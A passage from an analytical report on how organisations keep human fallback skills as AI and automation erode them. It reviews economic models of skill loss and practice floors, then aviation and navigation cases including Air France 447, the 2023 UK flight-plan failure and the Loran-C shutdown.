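The requirement is smaller if trainees are already on their way, if the interruption ends early, or if doing the work by hand keeps people's skill up. It grows quickly as training takes longer. With the same 10% loss and a lag of ten periods, the organisation would need about 2.6 times K*. Shortening the training or keeping a few people in training at all times can then be cheaper than holding more skill.

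### A minimum standard or the lowest expected cost

An organisation that minimises expected cost weights each harm by its probability, so it gives little weight to a rare interruption. A minimum standard, or floor, applies to every interruption, however rare.

Gan and Gan calculated the cost of requiring an organisation to keep enough human skill at all times to detect at least half of errors without the checker. With the weak and medium checkers, the requirement adds nothing to the cost, because the organisation would keep that much skill anyway. With the strong checker, it adds 0.106 per period to a cost of 0.701, or about 15%. The total of 0.807 is still less than half the cost with the weak checker, which is 1.835.

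If an organisation has estimated everything correctly and bears all the harm itself, setting a minimum level of reserve skill means deliberately spending more than that skill is worth. A minimum is useful because the estimates may be wrong. Few owners have enough experience of rare interruptions to know how often they happen or how long they last. Errors may also be more common during interruptions, for example when one software update both disables the checker and introduces faults. An organisation that assumes a constant error rate will then keep too little skill in reserve.

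Raising the floor from detecting 50% of errors to detecting 90% raises the capability required from 2.46 to 8.31. Accepting more false alarms during the interruption can partly make up for lower capability. If reviewers in the organisation with the strong checker wrongly flag and hold up 20% of sound changes instead of 5%, they detect 50.6% of errors at the start instead of 21.5%.

Suppose the organisation bears only 30% of the harm from missed errors, and its customers or the public bear the rest. With the medium checker, it then keeps a capability of 0.57 instead of 2.46, and finds 23% of errors at the start of an interruption instead of 50%. It underinvests in the fallback because others bear most of the harm, and making it liable for all the harm would correct this. Liability would not help with the strong checker, because in that case the organisation already bears all the harm and still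 finds only 21.5% of errors at the start of an interruption. A regulator who wants a higher rate would have to require it.

### Which workers a firm keeps in practice

An employer also has to decide which employees get the practice. Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, model a firm whose AI does better work than its employees but sometimes fails. They distinguish the AI's capability (the quality of its output when it works) from its reliability (the probability that it works), which people often lump together as "better AI". The firm chooses how much work to route through each employee. Routing more work this way lowers output now but builds or preserves skill for later.

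If workers cannot leave, the firm wants their skill only as a fallback. It sets a target skill level and lets the skills of workers well above it decline. It gives the most practice to its least-skilled workers, because beginners learn more from each hour and bringing them up to the target adds less to the wage bill. A more reliable AI lowers the target because the firm will need people less often. A more capable AI leaves it unchanged, since in this model the firm relies on workers' skill only when the AI is down.

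Reliability also makes skill harder to preserve, as Bainbridge argued in 1983. Workers lose skill while the AI does their job, and they learn by handling its failures. With the learning and forgetting rates behind one of Singh and colleagues' figures, their formula implies that people must stay involved in 57% of the work to keep their skill steady if the AI fails 45% of the time, and in 92% if it fails 5% of the time. Critical systems usually fail far less than 5% of the time, so real failures would provide almost no practice. Workers would have to get it from drills, which the model leaves out.

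When workers can move between two firms that pay the same market wage, the firms can attract them by offering practice. Singh and colleagues find that practice appeals most to skilled workers who are already close to the AI's level, because extra skill raises their future pay the most. A firm may therefore shift practice from its weakest workers to its strongest. With this competition, a more capable AI leads firms to offer more practice, because workers have more to learn.

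Because workers can move between firms, a firm also cannot keep all the skill it pays for. If workers care little about what a job teaches them, both firms provide less practice than a single employer would. One firm can even build skill while the other hires from the same labour pool. This is a second reason firms underinvest in skill, and liability alone would not remove it. A rule requiring equal practice at every firm might, because no firm could then save money by leaving the training to its rival. Singh and colleagues do not model such a rule.

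### The augmentation trap

Managers may also leave before the later effects of their decisions appear. *The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) models someone who chooses what share of a worker's tasks to give to AI. The worker's skill gradually moves towards a level that is lower when the AI's share is larger. Part of the AI's contribution is the same for every user, and part grows with the user's skill.

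Output jumps when people adopt AI. As their skill erodes, output may fall below where it would have been without AI, which Caosun and Aral call steady-state loss. Someone who foresees this may still adopt AI because the early gains are worth more than the later losses, so warning them about skill loss would not change that decision.

The augmentation trap is a stricter condition, in which workers are worse off over their lifetimes, by their own preferences, than if AI had never arrived. Workers who choose for themselves whether to use AI, and value skill only for what it adds to output, never fall into the trap, because they could have declined to use AI. The trap requires a deployment with steady-state loss and a large enough conflict between the person who decides how AI is used and the person who loses the skill. This conflict can arise because the manager has a shorter horizon than the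 worker, or because the worker values the skill for reasons the firm ignores, such as the chance to change employer.

In one illustration, a manager who expects to stay for three years gives AI 26% of the work, while a worker planning a ten-year career would give it 14%. The worker's skill settles at 75% of its potential under the manager's choice and at 86% under the worker's own. Caosun and Aral suggest tying part of managers' pay to the later skills of the staff they supervised. They also suggest redesigning the work, for instance by having junior lawyers draft their own analysis before they see the AI's.

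Their model has no interruptions, so it leaves out the value of skill as a fallback. Including interruptions would strengthen the argument, because a failed attempt by people to take back control after the manager has left harms successors, customers or the public. Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, derives a similar result for society as a whole. People adopt too much AI if it replaces their own exploratory work and they value their future ability to adapt less than society does.

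Catrinescu (2026), in *The Capability Transfer*, extends the model of Caosun and Aral from one worker to a firm with junior and senior staff. Juniors can become seniors only by practising on tasks that AI does not cover, and the supply of such tasks shrinks as AI improves. In the baseline simulation, the firm loses no output until 2032, then 1.5% by 2035 and 9% by 2050. Its capacity to do the work that AI does not cover falls much further, by 41% to 79% between 2035 and 2050, but an owner who watched only output would see nothing wrong for years.

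The dates deserve little weight, because Catrinescu had no measured rate for how fast AI absorbs experts' knowledge, but payroll data fit the first step. By June 2026, employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. Experienced workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap. However, the OECD found that the role of language models in young people's difficulties "appears to be limited".

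### How dependence can outlast its cause

In option theory, an owner may choose not to rebuild a fallback because it would cost more than it would save. Hysteresis can also arise from the way people choose their tools, without this calculation.

*Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) simulates a population in which everyone works either alone or with AI. The value of unaided work equals the worker's skill, which is 1 for an expert and 0 for someone who has lost it entirely. AI-assisted work has the same value for everyone. Skill grows with practice and erodes with AI use. From time to time, people compare themselves with a peer and tend to copy the peer if the peer is doing better.

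If people change their behaviour only by copying others, a population of experts takes up AI once AI-assisted work is worth more than 1. Without skill erosion, they would return to working alone as soon as that value fell below 1. With erosion, a population that depends on AI returns to working alone only if the value falls below 0.32. The first people to give up AI start with almost no skill and do poorly, so nobody copies them, and most go back to AI before they have relearned enough to be worth copying.

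A temporary advantage can then have permanent effects. In another simulation, a few people also switch at random. AI-assisted work is initially worth 60% as much as expert work done alone, and most people work alone. Its value rises to 120% for a while, as it might during a period of low prices, and then falls back to 60%. The population returns to working alone if the rise lasts 15 time units, but if it lasts 17, most people are still using AI long afterwards, even though it is worth less than the expert work they used to do. If people reconsider their tools about once a week, as Lambiotte assumes for illustration, the rise has to last roughly four months to have this effect.

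Doubling the speed of relearning raises the return threshold from 0.32 to 0.49, which makes a return easier. Faster forgetting does not change the threshold, but it reduces how long a temporary advantage must last to lock people in, from about 37 time units at the slowest rate tested to 11 at the fastest. An owner who wants to be able to go back should therefore prioritize refresher courses and teachers over measures that only slow forgetting.

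In *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, Huang and Vishnoi (2026) obtain a similar result for one person with nobody to copy. Their learner delegates more tasks to AI whenever the AI outperforms them, and fewer whenever it does worse. Depending on where they start, the learner ends up either fully skilled and delegating nothing, or unskilled and delegating everything.

A better AI makes full dependence on it more likely. Suppose a person and an AI are both at half of perfect skill. With Huang and Vishnoi's default rate of forgetting, the person gradually becomes fully dependent if they start by delegating more than a third of their tasks. If both are at 80% of perfect skill, the limit is a ninth.

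If the share of delegated work stays fixed, there is only one outcome instead of two. A learner who always delegates a fifth of the tasks settles at two-thirds of full skill, whatever their starting point. This supports a practice floor, a rule that sets a minimum amount of recent hands-on work for people who may have to take over. Regulators already impose such floors on pilots and reactor operators. In this model, the floor works by preventing good results from the AI from reducing practice below the minimum.

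The lock-in can weaken if AI-assisted work loses value as more people produce similar things, which Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026) assume in *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*. In their basic case, adoption jumps when the benefit of AI reaches 0.925 and collapses only when the benefit falls to 0.325. If similarity reduces the value of the work enough, this gap closes and people stop using AI at the same level of benefit at which they adopted it. This may protect novelists, but it would help most critical functions little, because a power station gains nothing from being run in an original way.

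### Can people recover if they practise again?

The models disagree most about what happens when people stop using AI and go back to practising.

| Model | Who decides | What happens when people practise again |
|---|---|---|
| Gan and Gan | An organisation that foresees skill loss | Skill recovers, at a cost |
| Singh and colleagues | A firm that foresees skill loss | Skill grows, fastest if the AI fails about half the time |
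| Caosun and Aral | A manager or worker who foresees skill loss | Half of the lost skill returns in about 2.3 years |
| Lambiotte | People who copy their peers and do not look ahead | Skill recovers, but they may go back to AI first |
| Huang and Vishnoi | A learner who follows recent results | Skill recovers, but they may go back to AI first |
| Battu | Users who may undervalue their future ability to adapt | Skill recovers only if enough of it is left |

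Lambiotte attributes the lock-in to people's choices, as do Huang and Vishnoi. An employer such as a grid operator could break it by ordering staff to work without AI until they had relearned the job, but nobody can give that order to a profession of independent consultants.

In Battu's model, withdrawing the AI may not be enough to restore human skill. People need some existing skill, as well as mentors and routines, to benefit from practice. Below a certain skill level, they keep getting worse even with the AI gone, unless someone pays for retraining. This result assumes increasing returns, meaning that practice builds skill faster where more skill already exists. Without that assumption, recovery is smooth. Even with it, the range of skill levels too low for recovery may be small. With the parameters behind Battu's own figures, people recover from any level above about 5% of the maximum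 if the AI is fully withdrawn.

Lambiotte, Battu, and Huang and Vishnoi leave out what happens when people retire or take other jobs. Gan and Gan count departures as a loss of skill, and Catrinescu simulates the shrinking supply of senior workers. For an owner planning over decades, losing the senior workers who train others may matter more than how much any one worker forgets.

The models also make conflicting assumptions about foresight. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) assumes that users consider only the short term, and cites evidence that individuals do use AI this way. On that assumption, a better AI can lower productivity in the long run. Large organisations can plan further ahead than individuals, but they may not, as the example of the three-year manager shows. *Adopting AI Technologies without Traps* (2026) also criticises earlier models for leaving out much of the randomness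 in AI adoption.

### What would settle it

Studies of endoscopists, pilots and programmers give some support for the idea that AI use erodes skill, but this may not hold for every task. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites two reviews, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved pupils' skills. It treats the effect of generative AI as an open question. Caosun and Aral acknowledge that their model rules out AI that teaches its users, and that people who stop writing routine code may get better at designing systems. Such new skills help a fallback only if people can use them while the AI is down.

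An owner most needs to know how fast skills fade. Frigerio and colleagues cite research that implies half-lives of weeks to months for cognitive skills, while Caosun and Aral assume 2.3 years. By the reserve formula, an organisation that must wait a year for new training needs about 1.35 times the required skill if the half-life is 2.3 years, and 16 times if it is three months. The 16-fold figure is too high where people regain skill by doing the job during the interruption. But for tasks that seldom come up even then, no organisation could hold a reserve that large, so organisations would have to keep people in regular practice or find help that arrives sooner.

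Gan and Gan propose measuring the loss of skill by planting known errors in expert-verified work, removing the checker, and scoring both the errors staff find and the sound work they wrongly flag. The tests have to be large, because even with 100 flawed and 100 sound cases, the standard error is about 0.8, roughly twice one period's loss of 0.37. A test of that size can show whether staff are far below a 90% standard, but not whether their skill has declined since the last test.

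To find out whether the automation causes the decline, Gan and Gan would introduce a checker to teams in random order and test them regularly without it. They would also assign extra training at random to see whether it prevents the loss. Caosun and Aral suggest randomly giving some managers short-term bonuses and others multi-year targets, which should affect staff skills if short horizons are the cause. The most useful experiment on hysteresis would be to withdraw AI from groups that had used it for different lengths of time and follow their recovery. If the groups that had lost the most skill also regained it disproportionately slowly, that would favour Battu's threshold over smooth recovery.

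Unplanned outages are a cheaper source of evidence, and Caosun and Aral recommend comparing people's work during an outage with what they could do before they had AI. But Gan and Gan point out that the system change that causes an outage may also make the work harder, which would distort the comparison. An owner who schedules the outage can choose the cases and have the checker switched back on if the staff are not ready.

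## Aviation: flying by hand and processing flight plans by hand

Aviation automated early but still keeps people ready to do much of the work, and it has had to use two of these human fallbacks. Pilots fly by hand when the autopilot disconnects, which can happen without warning, but they may lack the right practice. Air traffic control staff type in flight plans when the computer that processes them fails. They know what to do, but there are far too few of them, and in Britain they have about two hours before they can no longer keep up.

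### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on autopilot, 35,000 feet above the Atlantic, when ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure its airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and two copilots had to take over because the captain had left the cockpit to rest about eight minutes earlier. Four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 228 people on board.

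The crew's task was modest at first, judging by the BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), the official French investigation. The flight controls had switched to a backup mode that still kept the aircraft close to level flight, so the pilot flying only had to make moderate corrections, mostly to keep the wings level, and add some thrust. The crew then had to recognise that their airspeed readings were wrong and start the procedure for that fault, although no message on their screens identified it. If the aircraft came close to a stall, in which the wings lose lift, they had to lower the nose.

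The wrong speeds lasted about a minute at most on any display. A crew that held a steady attitude and enough thrust for that minute would probably have got correct speed readings back on an otherwise normal flight. But the copilot at the controls raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds, and the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute, losing speed. A continuous stall warning began 46 seconds after the disconnection and lasted 54 seconds, but neither copilot mentioned it. When the captain returned, about a minute and a half after the disconnection, the aircraft was falling at some 10,000 feet a minute, and he did not identify the stall either.

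The controls worked throughout, but the pilots had poor information. The cockpit had no direct display of the angle between the wings and the oncoming air, which determines whether an aircraft stalls. The stall warning cut out when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, so lowering the nose, which was the right response, could set it off again. Guidance bars on the main display disappeared and came back, and at times they indicated that the pilot should raise the nose.

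According to the BEA, neither copilot had trained in flying by hand at high altitude. Both had practised the procedure for unreliable airspeed in a simulator within the previous six months, but they did so at low altitude, there were no fault messages, and they expected the failure. Their stall exercises had been at about 10,000 feet, where the margin before a stall is wider than in cruise.

The accident is therefore weaker evidence of fading skill than it may seem. Airline pilots do not fly by hand in high-altitude cruise, so the copilots had never had much chance to learn how. A refresher course in what they already knew would not have taught them.

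The BEA studied earlier events in which crews had lost their airspeed readings in cruise. It found that the crews tended not to apply the emergency manoeuvre and often doubted the stall warning, but their aircraft had not strayed far from the intended path. Because a procedure existed, Airbus, Air France and the authorities considered the risk under control and concentrated on the probes. Air France fitted the first of its aircraft with a new model of probe two days before the accident. Crews could not be relied on to use the procedure, but this was harder to notice because the earlier flights had ended uneventfully.

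Those outcomes are also a reason not to treat the accident as typical. In the worked example, the fallback was worth keeping only if takeovers succeeded at least 71% of the time. One crash cannot show whether airline crews met that standard, and neither can the earlier incidents, because their outcomes may have depended more on the aircraft than on the crews.

### Recent practice and manual skill

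Simulator studies give a broader picture than a single accident. Gan and Gan summarise three of them:

| Study | Pilots tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ebbatson and colleagues, 2010 | Airline pilots | Manual handling was related to recent flying experience |
| Casner and colleagues, 2014 | Pilots who rely on cockpit automation | Control skills lasted better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires |
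| Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016 | 126 randomly selected airline pilots | Recent practice predicted performance on a manual precision approach better than total experience or time since flight school |

The results of Ebbatson and of Haslbeck and Hoermann are consistent with the view that skill fades without practice, so that last month's practice counts for more than thousands of hours flown long ago. But the results are observational, and pilots who like flying by hand may do more of it and may also have been better at it from the start. Only an experiment that assigned practice at random could separate the two explanations. Haslbeck and Hoermann also tested an approach to landing, which pilots have far more opportunity to fly by hand than a high-altitude cruise.

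Casner's finding partly corrects Bainbridge, who worried most about an operator's feel for how much to adjust and when. Pilots seem to keep that feel fairly well. They lose the ability to keep track of a flight and work out what has gone wrong more quickly, which agrees with a 1998 review by Arthur and colleagues that found cognitive skills decay faster than physical ones. Both kinds of skill failed on Air France 447. The first control inputs were too large, but the crew might have recovered if someone had recognised the stall.

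In 2013 the FAA, citing an increase in manual handling errors, encouraged airlines to include more hand flying in ordinary operations and in training. Later that year a working group of government and industry recommended that pilots get opportunities to practise. Hand flying is probably one of the cheapest fallbacks to practise, because pilots can do it on routine flights that have to be made anyway. To practise hand flying at high altitude, however, they need a simulator.

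In 2016, three years after the FAA asked for more practice in manual flight, the inspector general of the Department of Transportation reported that the FAA still lacked a way to make sure that pilots who relied on automation kept up their hand flying. The FAA was also poorly placed to determine how often pilots flew by hand, so it could not tell whether they were practicing more.

### Practice floors

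Under the FAA's 2026 rules, which Gan and Gan cite, airline pilots can fly a type of aircraft only if they have taken off and landed in it at least three times in the past 90 days. A pilot can meet that requirement without ever flying by hand in cruise or diagnosing a fault.

The Air France crew had done more than that. In the three months before the accident, the captain had made eight landings and the copilots seven and six, and each of the three had made at least five takeoffs. The copilot in the left seat had flown the outward leg to Rio to keep his rating current, because he had not landed an A330 since 9 March. The requirement for recent experience gave him another landing, as intended, but did not prepare him to lose airspeed readings at 35,000 feet.

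American reactor operators must meet a more demanding minimum of 56 to 60 hours of shifts a quarter, and those who lapse must complete the 40 supervised hours. Operators may spend most of their shifts watching a plant that is running well, so hours alone would do little to guarantee skill. But Gan and Gan report that operators must also pass an operating test every year and practise specified abnormal events annually, on a simulator where necessary. Airline pilots have simulator training and checks as well. The records of the Air France crew list plenty of both, but the exercises did not resemble the emergency.

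A minimum practice requirement should therefore be based on the events in which people will have to take over. The BEA recommended that European regulators require regular exercises in hand flying close to a stall and recovering from one, including at high altitude. It also noted that crews in simulators usually know roughly which failures are coming, so they get little practice in thinking clearly while startled. Varying the scenarios would help, though a scheduled session can't be entirely unexpected.

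The accident is also relevant to proposals to fly airliners with fewer pilots, for example by leaving one alone in the cockpit during cruise while the other rests. A lone pilot would have to fly the aircraft while diagnosing the fault. On Air France 447 two people divided those tasks, and the one who was not flying noticed the climb and asked his colleague several times to descend. The resting captain took about 90 seconds to return, twice as long as it took for the continuous stall warning to begin. A resting pilot can help only with problems that develop slowly, so an aircraft with one person at the controls would need automation that could keep it steady without reliable airspeed data. Having a second pilot in the cockpit does not guarantee a recovery either, since cooperation between the two copilots broke down within a minute.

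### The UK flight plan failure of August 2023

Air traffic controllers usually have more time than pilots to respond to a failure, because they can keep aircraft on the ground. On 28 August 2023, a public holiday and one of the busiest days of the year, the main and backup computers that process flight plans for UK airspace both failed at NERL, the company that controls en route traffic over the country. The *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), which a panel wrote for the CAA, Britain's aviation regulator, traced the failure to a single flight from Los Angeles to Paris.

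The flight plan included the waypoint code DVL, for Devil's Lake in North Dakota. Deauville in France, just beyond UK airspace, has the same code. The software matched the wrong one, calculated that the aircraft would leave UK airspace before entering it, and shut itself down so that controllers would not receive corrupt data. The backup received the same plan and shut down too, about 20 seconds after the plan first arrived.

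This was a correlated failure, in which several systems fail at once for the same reason. NERL had put the two computers in separate rooms with separate power supplies, but they ran the same software on the same type of hardware. This arrangement protected against a broken machine but not a mistake in the code. The system had processed more than 15 million flight plans before this combination of conditions occurred.

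People then had to enter the plans by hand. NERL's control centre at Swanwick had seven terminals for this, but only enough trained staff to correct the few plans that the computer normally rejected. Its other centre, at Prestwick, also had terminals, but the staff there had no training in entering complete plans. The computer handled 700 to 800 plans in a typical busy hour and about 900 at peak. Staff could enter about 60 an hour by hand, or 7% to 9% of normal capacity.

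Even that share overstates how much new traffic the fallback could support. The controllers' system stores flight data for the next four hours, so controllers could use the stored data at first. But the data become less accurate as aircraft change speed, route or height, and for safety staff have to update flights already in the air before they enter new ones. NERL told the CAA panel that after about two hours there are too many changes to enter by hand, however much data the system has stored.

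NERL and Eurocontrol, which manages the flow of air traffic across Europe, therefore restricted departures. The failure had begun at 08:32, according to The Independent. The limit was 360 flights an hour from 11:00, 60 from 12:20 and 30 from 13:00, less than 4% of the 800 plans in a busy hour. Actual traffic was somewhat higher, because the limits did not apply to long-haul flights from outside the region and NERL exempted some priority flights. NERL began to ease the restrictions at 15:24, nearly seven hours after the failure, and lifted them all by 18:03.

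The CAA panel found no reports of safety incidents resulting directly from the failure. The fallback kept aircraft apart but did very little to keep the service running. The failure affected more than 700,000 passengers and others, often for several days, and The Independent put the number of cancelled flights at 1,600.

### More people typing or a faster repair

The backlog shows why so small a fallback could not maintain the service. Suppose D plans arrive each hour, people can process a share f of them, and the outage lasts T hours. The backlog at the end is

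B = (1 − f) × D × T

If the restored system can handle C plans an hour and new ones arrive at D an hour, clearing a backlog of B plans takes B / (C − D) hours.

If 750 plans arrive each hour and people process 60 of them by hand, the fraction processed by hand, f, is 0.08. After seven hours the backlog is 0.92 × 750 × 7 = 4,830 plans. If the restored system processes 900 plans an hour while 750 new ones arrive, it reduces the backlog by only 150 an hour and needs about 32 hours to clear it. Real queues never grow that long, because airlines cancel flights and demand falls at night. Aircraft and crews may also be in the wrong places even after the computer has caught up. Despite these limits, the formula is useful for comparing remedies.

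| Case | Backlog | Hours to clear it |
|---|---|---|
| 60 plans an hour by hand, seven-hour outage | 4,830 | 32 |
| 120 plans an hour by hand, seven-hour outage | 4,410 | 29 |
| 60 plans an hour by hand, four-hour outage | 2,760 | 18 |
| 80% of plans by hand, seven-hour outage | 1,050 | 7 |

Doubling the manual rate makes little difference because the share processed by hand is so small. NERL estimated that making hand processing a real substitute, at 80% of automatic capacity, would take about 200 more staff, working round the clock for the seven busiest months, at a holding cost of £10.75 million a year. It also argued that so much manual entry would introduce more errors and create an unacceptable safety risk. The CAA panel accepted that the expansion was not justified on safety or cost grounds.

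The cost argument looks reasonable, though it relies on NERL's own estimate. The panel estimated that the incident cost roughly £75 million to £100 million in total. If the extra staff had prevented 80% of that, they would pay for themselves only if a similar failure happened at least every six or seven years. They would also need regular drills, because on most days they would have no complete plans to enter. But NERL had less incentive to pay for them than the country as a whole did, because airlines alone lost about £65 million and passengers bore much of the rest.

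NERL might have cut the outage from seven hours to about four, at almost no cost, by calling the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, three hours earlier. The engineer with detailed knowledge of the system was on call at home and took an hour and a half to reach the site. The team waited more than three hours after the failure to call in its own design expert and more than four to call the manufacturer, which estimates that it then found the solution within 30 minutes. An earlier call might have saved less than three hours, because the manufacturer said that the engineers' earlier work had helped it rule out several causes.

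NERL calculated that keeping such an engineer on site at all times would require 102 more engineering staff, at £11.5 million to £16.9 million a year, and doubted that they could maintain their expertise without regular project work. The CAA panel recommended matching on-site cover to demand, and saw a case for more cover in the busy summer months. It also asked NERL to look for ways to keep as much airspace open as possible during a failure without hiring all the extra staff.

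A fallback can be worth keeping even if it supports much less than normal service, as with the ground beacons aircraft can use when satellite navigation fails. But its owner should know in advance how much of the service it can support and plan for the rest. NERL's manual terminals were adequate for correcting rejected plans and for keeping airborne flights safe while traffic fell. They could not keep a holiday schedule going, so for that purpose they were only a nominal fallback.

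### The US ground stop of November 2026

The FAA stopped all departures during the American ground stop of 13 November 2026. Hanson (2026) reports in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* that instability spread across 17 of the agency's 22 en route control centres at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time, and that traffic did not resume until 8:15 p.m. By the FAA's count, airlines cancelled about 12,462 flights, though the ground stop did not directly cause all of them.

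The FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, testified that a contractor had accidentally set off the failure while trying to solve a network problem (Chappell, 2026, *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop*). The contractor, L3Harris, blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, which a recent change from copper wire to fibre had made worse. Roughly 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds then overwhelmed the FAA's ageing equipment. The manufacturer of the routers where these attempts began said the routers had worked as the installer configured them.

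The FAA's weakness was that its backup communications ran on the same network as the main ones, so a single fault could affect both, much as a single flight plan had shut down both of NERL's computers. Nobody has linked the failure to AI, although the FAA had expanded SMART, its AI-powered system for planning air traffic, to the whole country only three days earlier, according to Roda.

The controllers were at work and still knew how to do their jobs, but they lacked a dependable network, so more staff or more practice would have done little to restore departures. A second, independent network might have let some flights leave, and the FAA would have had to decide how much traffic it should be able to carry.

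The value of a second communications network depends partly on how often it would be needed. This was the second nationwide stop in less than four years, after one in January 2023 when a system that sends notices to pilots malfunctioned, according to PBS News' *Thousands of flights canceled as airlines work to recover* (2026). Two events are too few for a reliable rate, and a second network might not have helped in 2023. Since November the FAA has switched off the flood-causing function on more than 60 other routers, and L3Harris has asked the manufacturer for a software change. Those measures make the same failure less likely, but controllers would still have no other network to use if the main one failed for a different reason.

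## Navigation: what was kept for the day satellite signals fail

Ships and aircraft now find their position mainly with the Global Positioning System (GPS), a set of American satellites. A receiver calculates where it is from the signals of several satellites. Navigators used to work this out with charts, radio bearings and the stars. The signals also carry precise time, which phone networks, power grids and stock exchanges use to stay synchronised. But the signals are weak by the time they reach the ground. A transmitter can drown them out (jamming) or imitate them so that receivers report a false position (spoofing), and a solar storm can distort them across a whole country.

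A crew that loses GPS can still steer, but it needs another way to find its position and enough practice to use it. The United States had three such backups. The Coast Guard switched off a radio network called Loran-C, the FAA kept part of its network of VOR beacons, and the Navy stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars and then resumed some of the teaching.

### Loran-C

Loran-C stations sent radio pulses, and a receiver worked out its position from small differences in their arrival times. The signals were powerful, very hard to jam and came from the ground, so most faults that could disable GPS would have left them working. By most estimates, the 24 American stations cost less than $40 million a year to run, about a fifth of the price of launching one GPS satellite, according to NCSLI Measure's *The End of an Era* (2010).

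In 2006 an independent team led by Bradford Parkinson, a principal designer of GPS, unanimously advised the U.S. government to finish upgrading the Loran-C network to a more accurate version, eLoran, and keep it as the national backup to GPS for 20 years. Inside GNSS's *USCG Publishes Loran-C Termination; DHS Says Not Needed for GPS Backup* (2010) reported that the government had spent $160 million on the upgrade over ten years before abandoning it.

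The case for closing Loran was that hardly anyone still used it. Manufacturers would not build eLoran receivers until the government committed to the system, and without receivers its supporters could not show how useful it was. President Obama cited Loran as an example of waste in 2009. Congress then allowed the shutdown if the Coast Guard certified that closing Loran would not endanger shipping and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) certified that the country did not need it as a backup for GPS. Both did, and most of the stations went off the air on 8 February 2010.

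DHS had still not decided whether the country needed a single national backup for precise timing. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Terminate Long Range Aids to Navigation (Loran-C) Signal* (2010), the official notice of the shutdown, said that the government promised to keep studying the question and did not need a working Loran to do so. The study could continue without Loran, but a finding in favour of a backup would have been worth more with the stations still running. Quasi-option value measures this kind of loss. Senator Susan Collins argued that the law required DHS to decide before the shutdown.

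Congress returned to the question several times, according to *LORAN-C Infrastructure & E-LORAN*, a US government summary. On 15 October 2010, two weeks after the deadline for the last stations to stop transmitting, a new law required DHS to finish its study. A law passed in December 2014 temporarily barred the government from dismantling the old stations, and Congress replaced that ban just over a year later. In December 2018 Congress ordered the Department of Transportation to set up a land-based backup for GPS timing, but only "subject to the availability of appropriations". Eight years later, the United States still has no such national system.

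### The VOR beacons

A VOR is a radio beacon on the ground that gives a pilot the aircraft's bearing from it. Pilots can cross the country by flying from one beacon to the next, and before GPS most of them did. As aircraft moved to satellite navigation, the FAA had to decide how many beacons to keep in case it failed.

The FAA decided which radio beacons to keep by starting from what a pilot would need if GPS failed. Under the policy in its *Provision of Navigation Services for the Next Generation Air Transportation System* (2016), an aircraft anywhere over the contiguous United States should be within 100 nautical miles (185 km) of an airport where it can land using older radio aids, without GPS or radar. Pilots should also be able to pick up a beacon almost anywhere at 5,000 feet or more above the ground. The FAA chose the airports first, then looked for the smallest set of beacons that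 would serve them. It added other beacons for military use, flights arriving from overseas, and routes through the western mountains.

Fewer beacons can do this because the FAA extended the range at which pilots may rely on many of them, from 40 to 70 nautical miles at 5,000 feet. That triples the area each one covers, and aircraft need no new equipment. As of July 2025, the FAA planned to reduce the network from 896 beacons to 594, according to its *Backup Navigation During a GPS Disruption* (2025).

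Lawrence (2026), in *FAA Navigation Programs Update*, told a civil GPS committee that by April 2026 the FAA had shut down 215 of the 303 beacons it then planned to close, and was about to end the closure programme because of limited funds and other priorities. That leaves about 680 beacons in service, although the FAA's regional offices may still close more.

The FAA does not have to replace the beacons it closes, but its briefings give no figure for the savings. It will soon have to spend money on the rest. Most of the beacons are more than 30 years old and, in Lawrence's words, "becoming unsustainable". The FAA has no contract for buying new ones and cannot afford to develop a new model. It is considering buying commercial replacements and taking parts from some beacons to repair others. Ending the closure programme early spared it the cost of further closures, but it now has to maintain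 almost 90 more old beacons than it had planned.

The beacons are also useless to a pilot who has no receiver or has forgotten how to use it. Airlines must carry a navigation system that works without GPS, but private aircraft with the most accurate type of GPS receiver don't have to, as long as the service that corrects GPS signals is working. The FAA advises pilots to fly a VOR approach now and then to stay in practice, and warns them not to load the approach into their GPS first.

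Most airliners would use a different backup, which calculates position from the distances to several ground beacons. This backup still has gaps. The FAA had built only 17 of 126 planned new sites by July 2025 and expects to finish in 2035.

### Navigating by the stars

A navigator with a sextant, an accurate clock and a set of tables can find a ship's position from the height of the sun or stars above the horizon. Some accounts give 1998 as the year the US Naval Academy stopped teaching this. Others give 2006, including *Charting a New Course* (Arneson, 2015), written for the Academy's public affairs office. Both dates could be right if the Academy dropped its full course in 1998 and the remaining lessons in 2006, but Arneson does not mention an earlier cut. The Navy's training programme at civilian universities stopped teaching the subject in 2000, and its school for officer candidates did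 not teach it.

The Naval Academy resumed teaching celestial navigation in 2015 on orders from the head of the Navy. Midshipmen now get three hours of "celestial familiarization" within a longer navigation course, with slides, homework and tests. That is enough time to explain the method, but probably not enough for a student to learn to take a reading from a moving deck, work through the calculation and notice when the answer is wrong. The Navy probably can't rely on most officers with only this training to navigate by the stars in an emergency.

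Nearly 600 midshipmen a year see celestial navigation used at sea on summer cruises, and the Academy's offshore sailing team relies on it in a race to Bermuda once the boats are 50 miles from land.

The lessons may be more useful for shortening the time needed to rebuild the skill. The Academy again has instructors who teach the subject, and the Navy requires it of new officers, so a future expansion of training would not have to start from nothing. The Navy could also test the skill easily during an ocean crossing by having an officer work out the ship's position with the GPS display covered while a colleague compares the result with the true position. Arneson does not report any such test, or any occasion when a Navy ship has needed the skill.

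### What a backup for GPS is worth

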